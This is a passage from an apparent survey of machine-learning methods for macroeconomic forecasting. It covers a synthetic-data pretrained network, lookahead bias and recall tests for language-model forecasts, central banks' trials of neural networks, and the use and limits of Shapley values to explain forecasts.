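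The researchers first trained the network on about ten million artificial series, which cannot contain any real outcomes. Some were smooth trends with seasonal patterns, while others jumped between levels, had sudden spikes or drifted back to an average that occasionally shifted. Each series was cut at a random point, and the network forecast up to 60 steps beyond it. This stage took 28 hours on one graphics processor and had to be done only once.

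They then adapted the network to each monthly vintage of FRED-MD in turn, starting with August 1999:

1. They fitted a factor model, Bayesian VARs and a separate autoregression for each series to the figures available in that month.
2. They used these models to simulate artificial economies, each with 400 months of data. To capture patterns the models might miss, they built others by joining randomly chosen stretches of the actual vintage. This gave 2,100 artificial economies in total.
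3. They trained the network for 6,000 more steps on random extracts from these economies, which took nine minutes.

The update takes less than 45 minutes, so a forecasting office could repeat it every month. Retraining Chronos-2 for each of about 300 vintages would be impractical.

In the test, every model used the data vintage from the month in which the forecast was made. The researchers compared the forecasts with the figures published about six months after the month being forecast, and left out forecasts for the first half of 2020. The next table gives the median, across 123 series, of each model's RMSE divided by the AR(1)'s.

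| Model | Current month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian VAR | 1.007 | 0.991 | 1.017 | 1.013 | 1.029 |
| Factor model | 0.977 | 0.979 | 1.004 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 0.984 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.003 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.952 | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.996 |
| MACROCAST | 0.959 | 0.971 | 0.987 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

MACROCAST was more accurate than the AR(1) in about 80 per cent of combinations of series and horizon. Across all the series, it matched or slightly beat Chronos-2 at horizons of one month or longer. On 18 headline series, however, Chronos-2 had the lower median at five of the six reported horizons. MACROCAST's strength was that it rarely did much worse than the benchmark, with only about 1 per cent of its ratios above 1.10 at one month. The Bayesian VAR beat the AR(1) on only 17 per cent of the series at twelve months.

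These gains are broad but very small. A ratio of 0.995 means a typical error of 1 percentage point becomes 0.995 points. Chronos-2's lead over the AR(1) at one month was 2.3 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent in the earlier comparison. The earlier test used revised data but also covered different years, so revisions may not explain the whole difference.

Results for individual series are more varied:

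| Series and horizon | Bayesian VAR | Chronos-2 | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll employment, 1 month | 0.855 | 0.849 | 0.747 |
| Payroll employment, 12 months | 1.042 | 0.963 | 0.900 |
| Unemployment rate, 1 month | 0.814 | 0.811 | 0.958 |
| Unemployment rate, 12 months | 1.046 | 0.991 | 1.001 |
| Industrial production, 1 month | 0.962 | 1.011 | 0.987 |
| Industrial production, 12 months | 1.040 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
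| Federal funds rate, 1 month | 1.557 | 0.874 | 0.863 |
| Federal funds rate, 12 months | 1.126 | 1.009 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST's clearest success was in forecasting employment, where its gains were statistically significant at every horizon. For unemployment one month ahead, the linear VAR was about as accurate as Chronos-2 and much more accurate than MACROCAST. MACROCAST's lead on the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, came largely from its forecasts during the rapid cuts of 2008–09. It did worse than the AR(1) when the rate rose steadily in 2022–23.

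Chronos-2 forecast housing much more accurately than MACROCAST, with a median ratio of 0.762 at twelve months against 0.921. Carriero and colleagues suggest that Chronos-2's broader training data may partly explain the difference. Those data could have made it better at forecasting slow cycles in general, or they could have included the housing collapse, and this test cannot separate the two explanations.

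MACROCAST is good evidence that a pretrained network can forecast economic series without access to the outcomes and without hundreds of millions of weights. The researchers see its gains around recessions as a sign that it captures nonlinear behaviour, but the evidence for this is weaker. For each vintage, 1,200 of the 2,100 artificial economies came from linear models, so the network may have learned mainly to combine the forecasts of several linear models, which usually improves accuracy.

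The design also retains a little hindsight. Carriero and colleagues acknowledge that they took the list of series and their transformations from a 2016 paper. They also chose the types of artificial series in the 2020s, already knowing what kinds of crises had occurred.

### Asking a language model for a forecast

A language model is a network trained to predict the next word in a text, and a forecaster can ask one what inflation will be next year. In a 2024 working paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici asked a model for inflation forecasts for past dates and instructed it to ignore anything that happened later. Carriero and colleagues report that the model's mean squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters at most horizons.

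The comparison is fair only if the model followed the instruction. The model's training text probably included news reports, official publications and later histories that state what inflation turned out to be. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici raised this problem themselves. A time-series model can benefit from past outcomes only through weights fitted to numbers, while a language model may also be able to state the figure for a given month.

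In 2025, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu asked a language model for past values of economic and financial variables. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) reports that the model often reproduced figures from before the end of its training data almost exactly. Hiding identifying details or telling the model to respect a cut-off date did not prevent this.

Crane and colleagues (2025) studied how well language models recall US economic data. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, report that the models returned a mixture of data vintages for real GDP growth. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a model asked about 2008 uses the figures available then, even if it shows no sign of using the outcome.

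Crane and colleagues also proposed a regression test for lookahead bias, the use of information from after the forecast date. The test assumes that forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters are rational. A rational forecaster's errors cannot be predicted from information available at the time, so a model that predicts them must be using later information. Eliseev and Seleznev consider rationality a strong assumption. One reason to doubt it is that the forecasters responded slowly to the inflation of 2021.

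### Fake dates and recall scores

Eliseev and Seleznev's own tests do not rely on any assumption about professional forecasters. In their example, they tell the model that today is 15 May 2005 and that it must not use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, except for three figures in the prompt: an interest rate of 3.0 per cent, GDP growth of 3.6 per cent and inflation of 3.5 per cent. They then ask it to forecast the Federal Reserve's interest rate a year later. One model, Kimi-K2, answered 5.0 per cent, which was the actual rate in mid-May 2006, but a single correct answer could come from skill, luck or recall.

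In the first test, the model answers the same question many times with the real date and many times with a fake date well after the model's release. The three figures and the cut-off date stay the same. If the forecasts don't depend on anything the model learned about the years after 2002, the two sets should have the same distribution. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use information about what happened next.

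The second test also moves the cut-off date, to look for what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. For a date within its training data, a model may have learned details of policy debates and current events. It will lack these details when forecasting a period after its release, so its accuracy on past dates can be misleading even if it never uses the outcomes.

None of the language models that Eliseev and Seleznev tried passed either test. This is a strong reason to distrust those models' accuracy on past data, at least with similar prompts, but it does not show how much of that accuracy came from leakage. Some of the difference may also have another cause, since a human expert whose knowledge stopped in 2002 might answer more cautiously about a date decades later than about 2005, even when given the same three figures.

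Gao and colleagues measure recall more directly, using share prices and company investment. They give Meta's language model Llama 3.3 only a company's name and a date, and ask whether its share price went up or down that day. The model can also answer "unknown". They then read off the probability it assigns to each answer and calculate

recall score = probability of "up" + probability of "down"

The model assigned a probability of 0.9999 to "up" for the photography company Kodak on 29 July 2020. Kodak's shares had roughly quadrupled at their peak that day, after news of a government loan. The average score across companies was well above zero for the years covered by the training data, which ended in December 2023, but almost zero in 2024.

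Next, Gao and colleagues asked the model to forecast share returns from news headlines, and estimated a regression of this form:

return = a + b × forecast + c × recall score + d × (forecast × recall score) + error

If d is positive, the forecasts are more informative on days when the model recalls more, which suggests that recall contributes to them. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the recall score raised the effect of the forecast by about 32 per cent. For forecasts of company investment from earnings calls, the figure was about 12 per cent.

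High recall scores are also likely to fall on days with major news, when headlines may truly be more informative. Gao and colleagues respond that the effect disappears in 2024. That supports their interpretation, but nearly all recall scores in 2024 were close to zero, which makes any effect hard to detect. The percentages are also not a reliable guide to economic forecasts. Recall could be a greater problem there, because newspapers mention national inflation and unemployment figures far more often than an average company's share price on a given day.

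Stevanović tried to make leakage cancel out instead of measuring it. The language models Claude and ChatGPT forecast 2021 inflation while playing either an experienced economist or a young one. Both roles received the same data and instructions, so if leakage raises both forecasts equally, it drops out of the difference between them. The experienced economist forecast higher inflation at first, and the gap narrowed as more data arrived. Older and younger Americans' inflation expectations differed in a similar way in 2021. But leakage could raise the two forecasts by different amounts if the role affects how much the model draws on later events, for example because texts about the inflation surge often quote economists who remembered the 1970s.

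### Forecasts made before the outcome

The simplest way to rule out recall is to test a model only on figures published after its release. Eliseev and Seleznev note that there are still too few such figures to judge the models reliably. In its first year, a language model can be tested on only twelve forecasts of monthly inflation and four of quarterly GDP growth, and by then newer models will have replaced it. Reaching Adya and Collopy's minimum of more than forty forecasts would take over three years even with monthly data.

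A language model also needs current information to forecast the present. The AI Inflation Expectations project lets models search the internet, which Eliseev and Seleznev think may partly make up for the background they lack. Searching can't reveal an outcome that does not yet exist, but in a test on past dates it can return pages written or ranked with later knowledge.

Pretrained time-series models are easier to test this way. Published weights cannot contain information from after their release, so a researcher can wait several years and then run the original version on each vintage. For Chronos-2, the test could begin with figures published after October 2025.

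Some researchers are instead training language models only on text written before a given date, as Carriero and colleagues did with numerical data. Gao and colleagues report that Kelly, Malamud, Schwab and Xu have trained a model with 4 billion weights on a trillion date-filtered words and word fragments. With a series of such models, researchers could forecast each past year using one trained only on earlier text. Eliseev and Seleznev caution that such models have so far been several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading ones, which lowers their quality.

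## Use by official forecasters, and the demand for explanations

A central bank that used a neural network to forecast every quarter and kept those forecasts could later test the network without hindsight. The central banks of New Zealand and Britain have tried neural networks, but they build their main forecasts from other models and from judgement. Their reports on the networks include tests on past data but no record of live forecasts.

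### The Reserve Bank of New Zealand

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand had saved its data each time it prepared a forecast. Richardson, van Florenstein Mulder and Vehbi (2018), in *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, used these files to recreate 37 vintages of about 550 series. For every quarter from early 2009 to early 2018, they estimated GDP growth from the figures available nearly two months after the quarter ended, three or four weeks before the official release.

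Their network had one layer of ten hidden units, and they averaged the forecasts of 50 such networks. With 550 inputs, each network had about 5,500 weights, and the first one had only 56 quarters of data for fitting. The table compares the averaged forecast with some of the other methods. The lasso is a linear regression with a penalty that removes most of the inputs, and the bank's suite is the combined forecast of the statistical models the bank already used.

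| Model | RMSE relative to AR(1) | p-value | Mean absolute error relative to AR(1) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Lasso | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Bank's suite | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Factor model | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| Bayesian VAR | 1.12 | 0.29 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

The networks' RMSE was 5 per cent below that of the bank's suite and 2 per cent below that of the lasso. Whether their lead over the autoregression is statistically significant depends on the measure of error. Richardson and colleagues advise caution about the significance tests because 37 quarters is a small sample.

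The design also used some hindsight. Richardson and colleagues first chose the models' settings by cross-validation, but returned to standard values because these forecast better out of sample. They also found that a weighted combination of all the machine-learning forecasts added information to the bank's suite. But they obtained the weights by regressing actual growth on the forecasts, apparently over the same 37 quarters, which gave the combination an advantage that the suite did not have. An equally weighted combination, which needs no such hindsight, still had an RMSE 20 per cent below the autoregression's.

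Richardson and colleagues recommended adding machine learning to the bank's set of models. In its summary of a later version of their paper, *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning algorithms*, the bank likewise wrote that these methods have the "potential to improve" its official forecasts.

In April 2025 the Reserve Bank of New Zealand began to publish *Kiwi-GDP*, which is a dynamic factor model rather than a neural network. It replicates the New York Fed Staff Nowcast, and the bank updates it every Friday. Staff consider it alongside many other models and then apply their own judgement, so the official forecast can be very different. In *Nowcasting New Zealand GDP using a dynamic factor model*, Bayarmagnai found that the model and the official projections were about equally accurate overall, but that the official projections were much better during the pandemic. Bayarmagnai attributes this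 to expert judgement.

The Reserve Bank of New Zealand publishes the errors of its official forecasts. It reports that their accuracy has returned to near its pre-pandemic level since November 2022, but that its forecasts of domestically generated inflation were too low for most of the period from 2020. These errors reflect the combined effect of many models and people, so they don't measure the accuracy of any single model.

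New Zealand also has a public machine-learning tracker from outside the central bank. The New Zealand Initiative's *GDPLive* describes how the tracker estimates growth from companies' daily transactions and adds the official figure to its charts once it is published. The algorithm may not be a neural network, but a live test of one would also need to show each estimate beside the outcome.

### The Bank of England

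The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) describes the models that produce its forecasts. For the first two quarters, staff forecast inflation using regressions on the detailed components of consumer prices, and GDP and the labour market using a statistical model that combines surveys with official data. Beyond two quarters, they rely on COMPASS, a model built from economic theory about how households and firms behave. None of these models is a neural network. Staff also use other statistical models as complements or cross-checks.

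The Bank of England compared its published forecasts over the past decade with those of an autoregression, a Bayesian VAR, its COMPASS model without judgemental adjustments, and outside forecasters. None of these alternatives would have done better. The comparison did not include a neural network, so it gives no evidence of how one performs in live forecasting.

Bank of England staff have used a neural network to study inflation. Huw Pill, the bank's chief economist, lists it in *Recent experience with macroeconomic forecasting for UK monetary policy* among several approaches that inform the judgement behind the published forecast. He was wary of it because a flexible model may fit the period when inflation is rising and fail when inflation falls. He argued that the nonlinearity that makes the model attractive increases this risk.

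### Research at other institutions

Economists at other official institutions have also built neural networks, including Montes-Galdón at the European Central Bank, Cook and Smalter Hall at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, and the developers of BISTRO at the Bank for International Settlements. Chi and colleagues report that the International Monetary Fund used neural networks in its 2024 work on macroeconomic risk.

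These research studies show that these institutions are interested in neural networks and have the technical ability to use them, but not whether any of the four relies on a network in its regular forecasts. An institution may publish a study of a network it never uses in a forecasting round, or may use one as a cross-check without writing about it.

### Why policymakers want reasons

Kourentzes and Fildes (2026), in *Beyond the numbers*, call central-bank decisions "hardly algorithmic". A committee discusses a forecast, adjusts it and then has to defend its decision. All three are harder if nobody can explain why the forecast is high or low. People who call neural networks black boxes are complaining that they lack this explanation.

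The committee has to know which effects a forecast already includes before adjusting it. Suppose members expect higher gas prices to add 1 percentage point to inflation, and a network has already raised its forecast by 0.8 points because of those prices. Adding the full point would count most of the effect twice.

The Bank of England's August 2022 forecast shows how important it can be to know a forecast's assumptions. According to Pill, it assumed that gas prices would stay close to their record high and that the government would give households and firms no further help. Each assumption was doubtful, and the combination was especially implausible because a government facing such prices would almost certainly act. The committee therefore distanced itself from the forecast. Members would have had more trouble deciding how far to trust the same figure if it had come from a neural network with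 no explanation.

Forecasters also need explanations when a forecast fails. In a review of the Bank of England's forecasting, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke recommended that staff identify large errors and their sources. The Bank has since done so for late 2022, when inflation peaked more than 8 percentage points above the mid-2021 forecasts, and attributes about half of the gap to energy prices. Richardson and colleagues wrote that if the accuracy of some of their machine-learning models deteriorated, it might be hard to find out why.

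Finally, central banks use forecasts to explain their decisions to the public. Paul Conway, chief economist of the Reserve Bank of New Zealand, stressed in a 2025 speech that its interest-rate projection will change if the economic outlook does. Richardson and Williams, in *The role of forecasting in monetary policy*, add that published projections improve accountability and trust. A bank can hardly explain why it changed its projection if it does not know which news changed the forecast.

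### Changing one input, and sharing out the forecast

The oldest way to explain a network's forecast is to vary one input, hold the others fixed and record how the forecast changes. Refenes, Zapranis and Francis used this kind of sensitivity analysis in 1994 on networks that forecast share performance, and Gonzalez used it to plot the effect of interest rates on Canadian growth. The method is easy to understand, but the result can depend on the values chosen for the other inputs.

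A hypothetical network forecasts growth from two inputs, the yield spread and the change in share prices. The spread is now narrow and share prices have fallen.

| Yield spread | Share prices | Forecast growth (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 2.0 |
| Current | Average | 1.4 |
| Average | Current | 1.6 |
| Current | Current | 0.2 |

Starting from average conditions, moving only the spread to its current value lowers the forecast by 0.6 points, and moving only share prices lowers it by 0.4, for a total of 1.0. Starting from current conditions, returning only the spread to its average raises the forecast by 1.4 points, and returning only share prices to theirs raises it by 1.2, for a total of 2.6. Neither total matches the 1.8 points by which the forecast is below average, because each input has a larger effect when the other is also weak.

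Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game, solve this problem by averaging. The spread's value is the average of −0.6 and −1.4, or −1.0. The value for share prices is the average of −0.4 and −1.2, or −0.8. The two values add up to the full difference of −1.8.

With n inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

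The sum covers every set S of the other inputs, and s is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the average forecast when the inputs in S keep their current values and the software replaces the rest with values drawn from past data. With two inputs, both weights are one half, as in the example. With 25 inputs, the sum for each input covers almost 17 million sets, so researchers use approximations.

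### Explaining forecasts of US recessions

Seulki Chung's *Inside the black box* applies Shapley values to networks that forecast the probability of a US recession. Chung used 25 monthly indicators in the vintages available at the time, with data from 1967, and tested the forecasts from November 2006 to 2021. Because the National Bureau of Economic Research has announced the start or end of a recession up to 21 months late, Chung gave the models data in which the previous state continued until each announcement, as a forecaster would have assumed.

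One network was an LSTM. Another used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which simplify the LSTM by merging its separate memory with its output:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜgₜ

Here hₜ is the unit's value in month t, and gₜ is a candidate for its new value. The gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the unit moves towards the candidate. The strongest linear model used for comparison was a ridge logit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes with a penalty on large weights.

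Chung counted a probability of at least 0.5 as a recession forecast. The table converts the published rates into months. Each cell shows how many of the 20 recession months the model identified, followed by its number of false alarms in the other 159 months.

| Horizon | Ridge logit | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current month | 17, 17 | 18, 6 | 18, 7 |
| 1 month | 17, 14 | 18, 19 | 18, 2 |
| 3 months | 16, 16 | 13, 13 | 18, 6 |
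| 6 months | 16, 19 | 18, 15 | 8, 17 |
| 12 months | 10, 26 | 11, 16 | 14, 4 |

The GRU's results at one, three and twelve months are impressive, but it was the worst of the three at six months. There is no obvious economic reason why a model would predict a recession twelve months ahead but miss it at six, so chance in the fitting may have played a large part. The 20 recession months also come from only two recessions, with 18 of them from the one that began in December 2007.

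The choice of threshold also affects the comparison. A measure that needs no threshold is how often a model gives a randomly chosen recession month a higher probability than a randomly chosen other month. At the three-month horizon, the ridge logit did so 93 per cent of the time and the GRU 89 per cent. The ridge logit beat all the networks on this measure at every horizon except twelve months. On a measure that gives more weight to false alarms, the best network beat the ridge logit at all five horizons, so the ranking depends on which errors a forecaster wants to avoid.

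Chung then averaged the size of each indicator's Shapley values over the test period. Share prices ranked high for forecasts up to three months ahead, and the yield spread ranked high for forecasts a year ahead. A narrower spread raised the GRU's recession probability, as earlier research on recessions would suggest. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not show that the Shapley values describe the network accurately.

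The two models agreed much less on the full rankings than on the top-ranked indicators. The rank correlation between the GRU's ranking and the ridge logit's was between −0.24 and 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Chung suggests that the network weighs the indicators differently because it captures nonlinear relationships. But Chung also ranked the ridge logit's indicators by their average marginal effects, and this ranking's correlation with the Shapley value ranking was only 0.22 to 0.51, although both describe the same linear model. Some of the disagreement between the GRU and the ridge logit may therefore come from the methods of explanation, especially since Chung used a different approximation for each model.

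### Random starts and correlated inputs

Chung does not report whether the GRU's ranking would change with different random starting weights. This is worth checking because training Faraway and Chatfield's small airline network produced seven different sets of weights, most of which gave similar forecasts, and such ambiguity is worse when economic indicators move together.

Suppose three networks start from different random weights and end up nearly linear in two interest rates, the federal funds rate and the three-month Treasury bill rate. Both rates are now 2 percentage points above their averages. For a linear model, the Shapley value of an input is its coefficient multiplied by its distance from its average.

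| Network | Weight on funds rate | Weight on bill rate | Shapley value, funds rate | Shapley value, bill rate | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| B | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| C | −0.9 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |

As long as the two rates move together, the three networks make the same forecasts, and past data cannot show which is right. Their explanations conflict completely. A committee that saw only network C might conclude that a higher bill rate is good for growth.

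Replacing inputs with past values can also create combinations that have never occurred in the economy. To calculate v(S), the software may keep the funds rate at 5 per cent and draw a bill rate of 0.1 per cent from another decade. The training data place almost no limit on what a nonlinear network forecasts for such a combination, but the forecast still enters the Shapley values.

Chung's indicators include both of these interest rates, as well as housing starts and building permits. Chung cites research suggesting that correlated inputs do little harm to a network's output. That may be true of the forecasts, but the example shows that correlated inputs can still harm the explanations.

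Linear models have the same weakness. According to Chi and colleagues, De Mol and colleagues found that the lasso was about as accurate as ridge regression on macroeconomic data, but unstable in its choice of indicators. The lasso's short list of selected series is easy to read, but slightly different data could produce a different list.

As precautions, researchers can calculate Shapley values for many random starts and report their spread, and they can add up the values of closely related inputs. In the example, the combined effect of the two interest rates is −0.6 in every network.

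### Networks built from economic blocks

Philippe Goulet Coulombe's neural Phillips curve puts this grouping into the network itself. Besides spare capacity, the Phillips curve usually includes expected inflation and past inflation. Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger (2023), in *Dissecting UK service inflation via a neural network Phillips curve*, adapted the design at the Bank of England when services inflation had reached 6.9 per cent. Their forecast is a sum:

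forecast = inertia + input costs + expectations + output gap + international prices

A separate small network produces each term from its own group of series. The inertia network, for example, uses past services inflation and pay growth, while the output gap network uses many indicators of activity. The output gap is the difference between what the economy produces and what it can sustain. Because the forecast is the sum of the terms, economists can see directly how much each one contributes.

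Buckmann and colleagues used quarterly data from 1988 to early 2023 and forecast one quarter ahead. They found that input costs and inertia contributed most to the rise in services inflation from 2022. In earlier episodes, higher input costs had not led to higher inertia, so the model's results gave the committee reason to worry that inflation would last. They describe the forecasts as good out of sample, but their post does not compare them with forecasts from an autoregression.

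The labels need checking, because a network given indicators of activity may not use them as an economist would. In 2009, the output gap network gave mostly positive signals although the bank's own estimate of the gap was negative, and the model missed the fall in services inflation. Because the model adds the terms together, it also can't let one group strengthen another's effect. If a shortage of workers raises inflation more when expectations are already high, for example, the model can represent this only through series that the two groups share. Wages, costs and expectations also often rise together, so different random starts could still divide the same increase differently among the groups.

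The same economists later kept the blocks but replaced the networks with boosted decision trees. In *Boosted inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025), they restrict the direction in which an indicator can move the forecast, to separate demand from supply. *Blockwise Boosted Inflation* (Buckmann, Potjagailo and Schnattinger, 2025) applies this to monthly consumer prices and attributes the recent surge mainly to global supply shocks. Such restrictions rule out an explanation like network C's, but they build in the economists' theory, so the results are not independent evidence for it. The bank labels the paper as research in progress.

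### Whether accuracy is enough

Some statisticians reject the demand for explanations. Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that researchers should look first for the model that predicts best, because a simple model that predicts badly is easy to understand but describes its subject wrongly. On this view, a forecaster with a long record of small errors deserves trust even if no one can follow the reasoning, and a plausible story may only make people overconfident in a poor forecast.

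The argument is strongest for nowcasts, which estimate a figure that already exists. The Bank of England takes a similar view of the first two quarters of its forecast, which it leaves to purely statistical models because they tend to be more accurate at short horizons. It uses economic theory for the later quarters, which interest rates can still affect. The bank says forecasts for those quarters must also help the committee discuss and communicate its decisions, so accuracy is not the only or most relevant test.

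Breiman's argument also requires a clear gain in accuracy and a record long enough to establish it. In New Zealand, the networks' RMSE was only 2 per cent below that of a lasso, and nine years of quarterly forecasts did not establish that it was lower than an autoregression's. A central bank there would lose very little accuracy by choosing the lasso, whose weights it can read.
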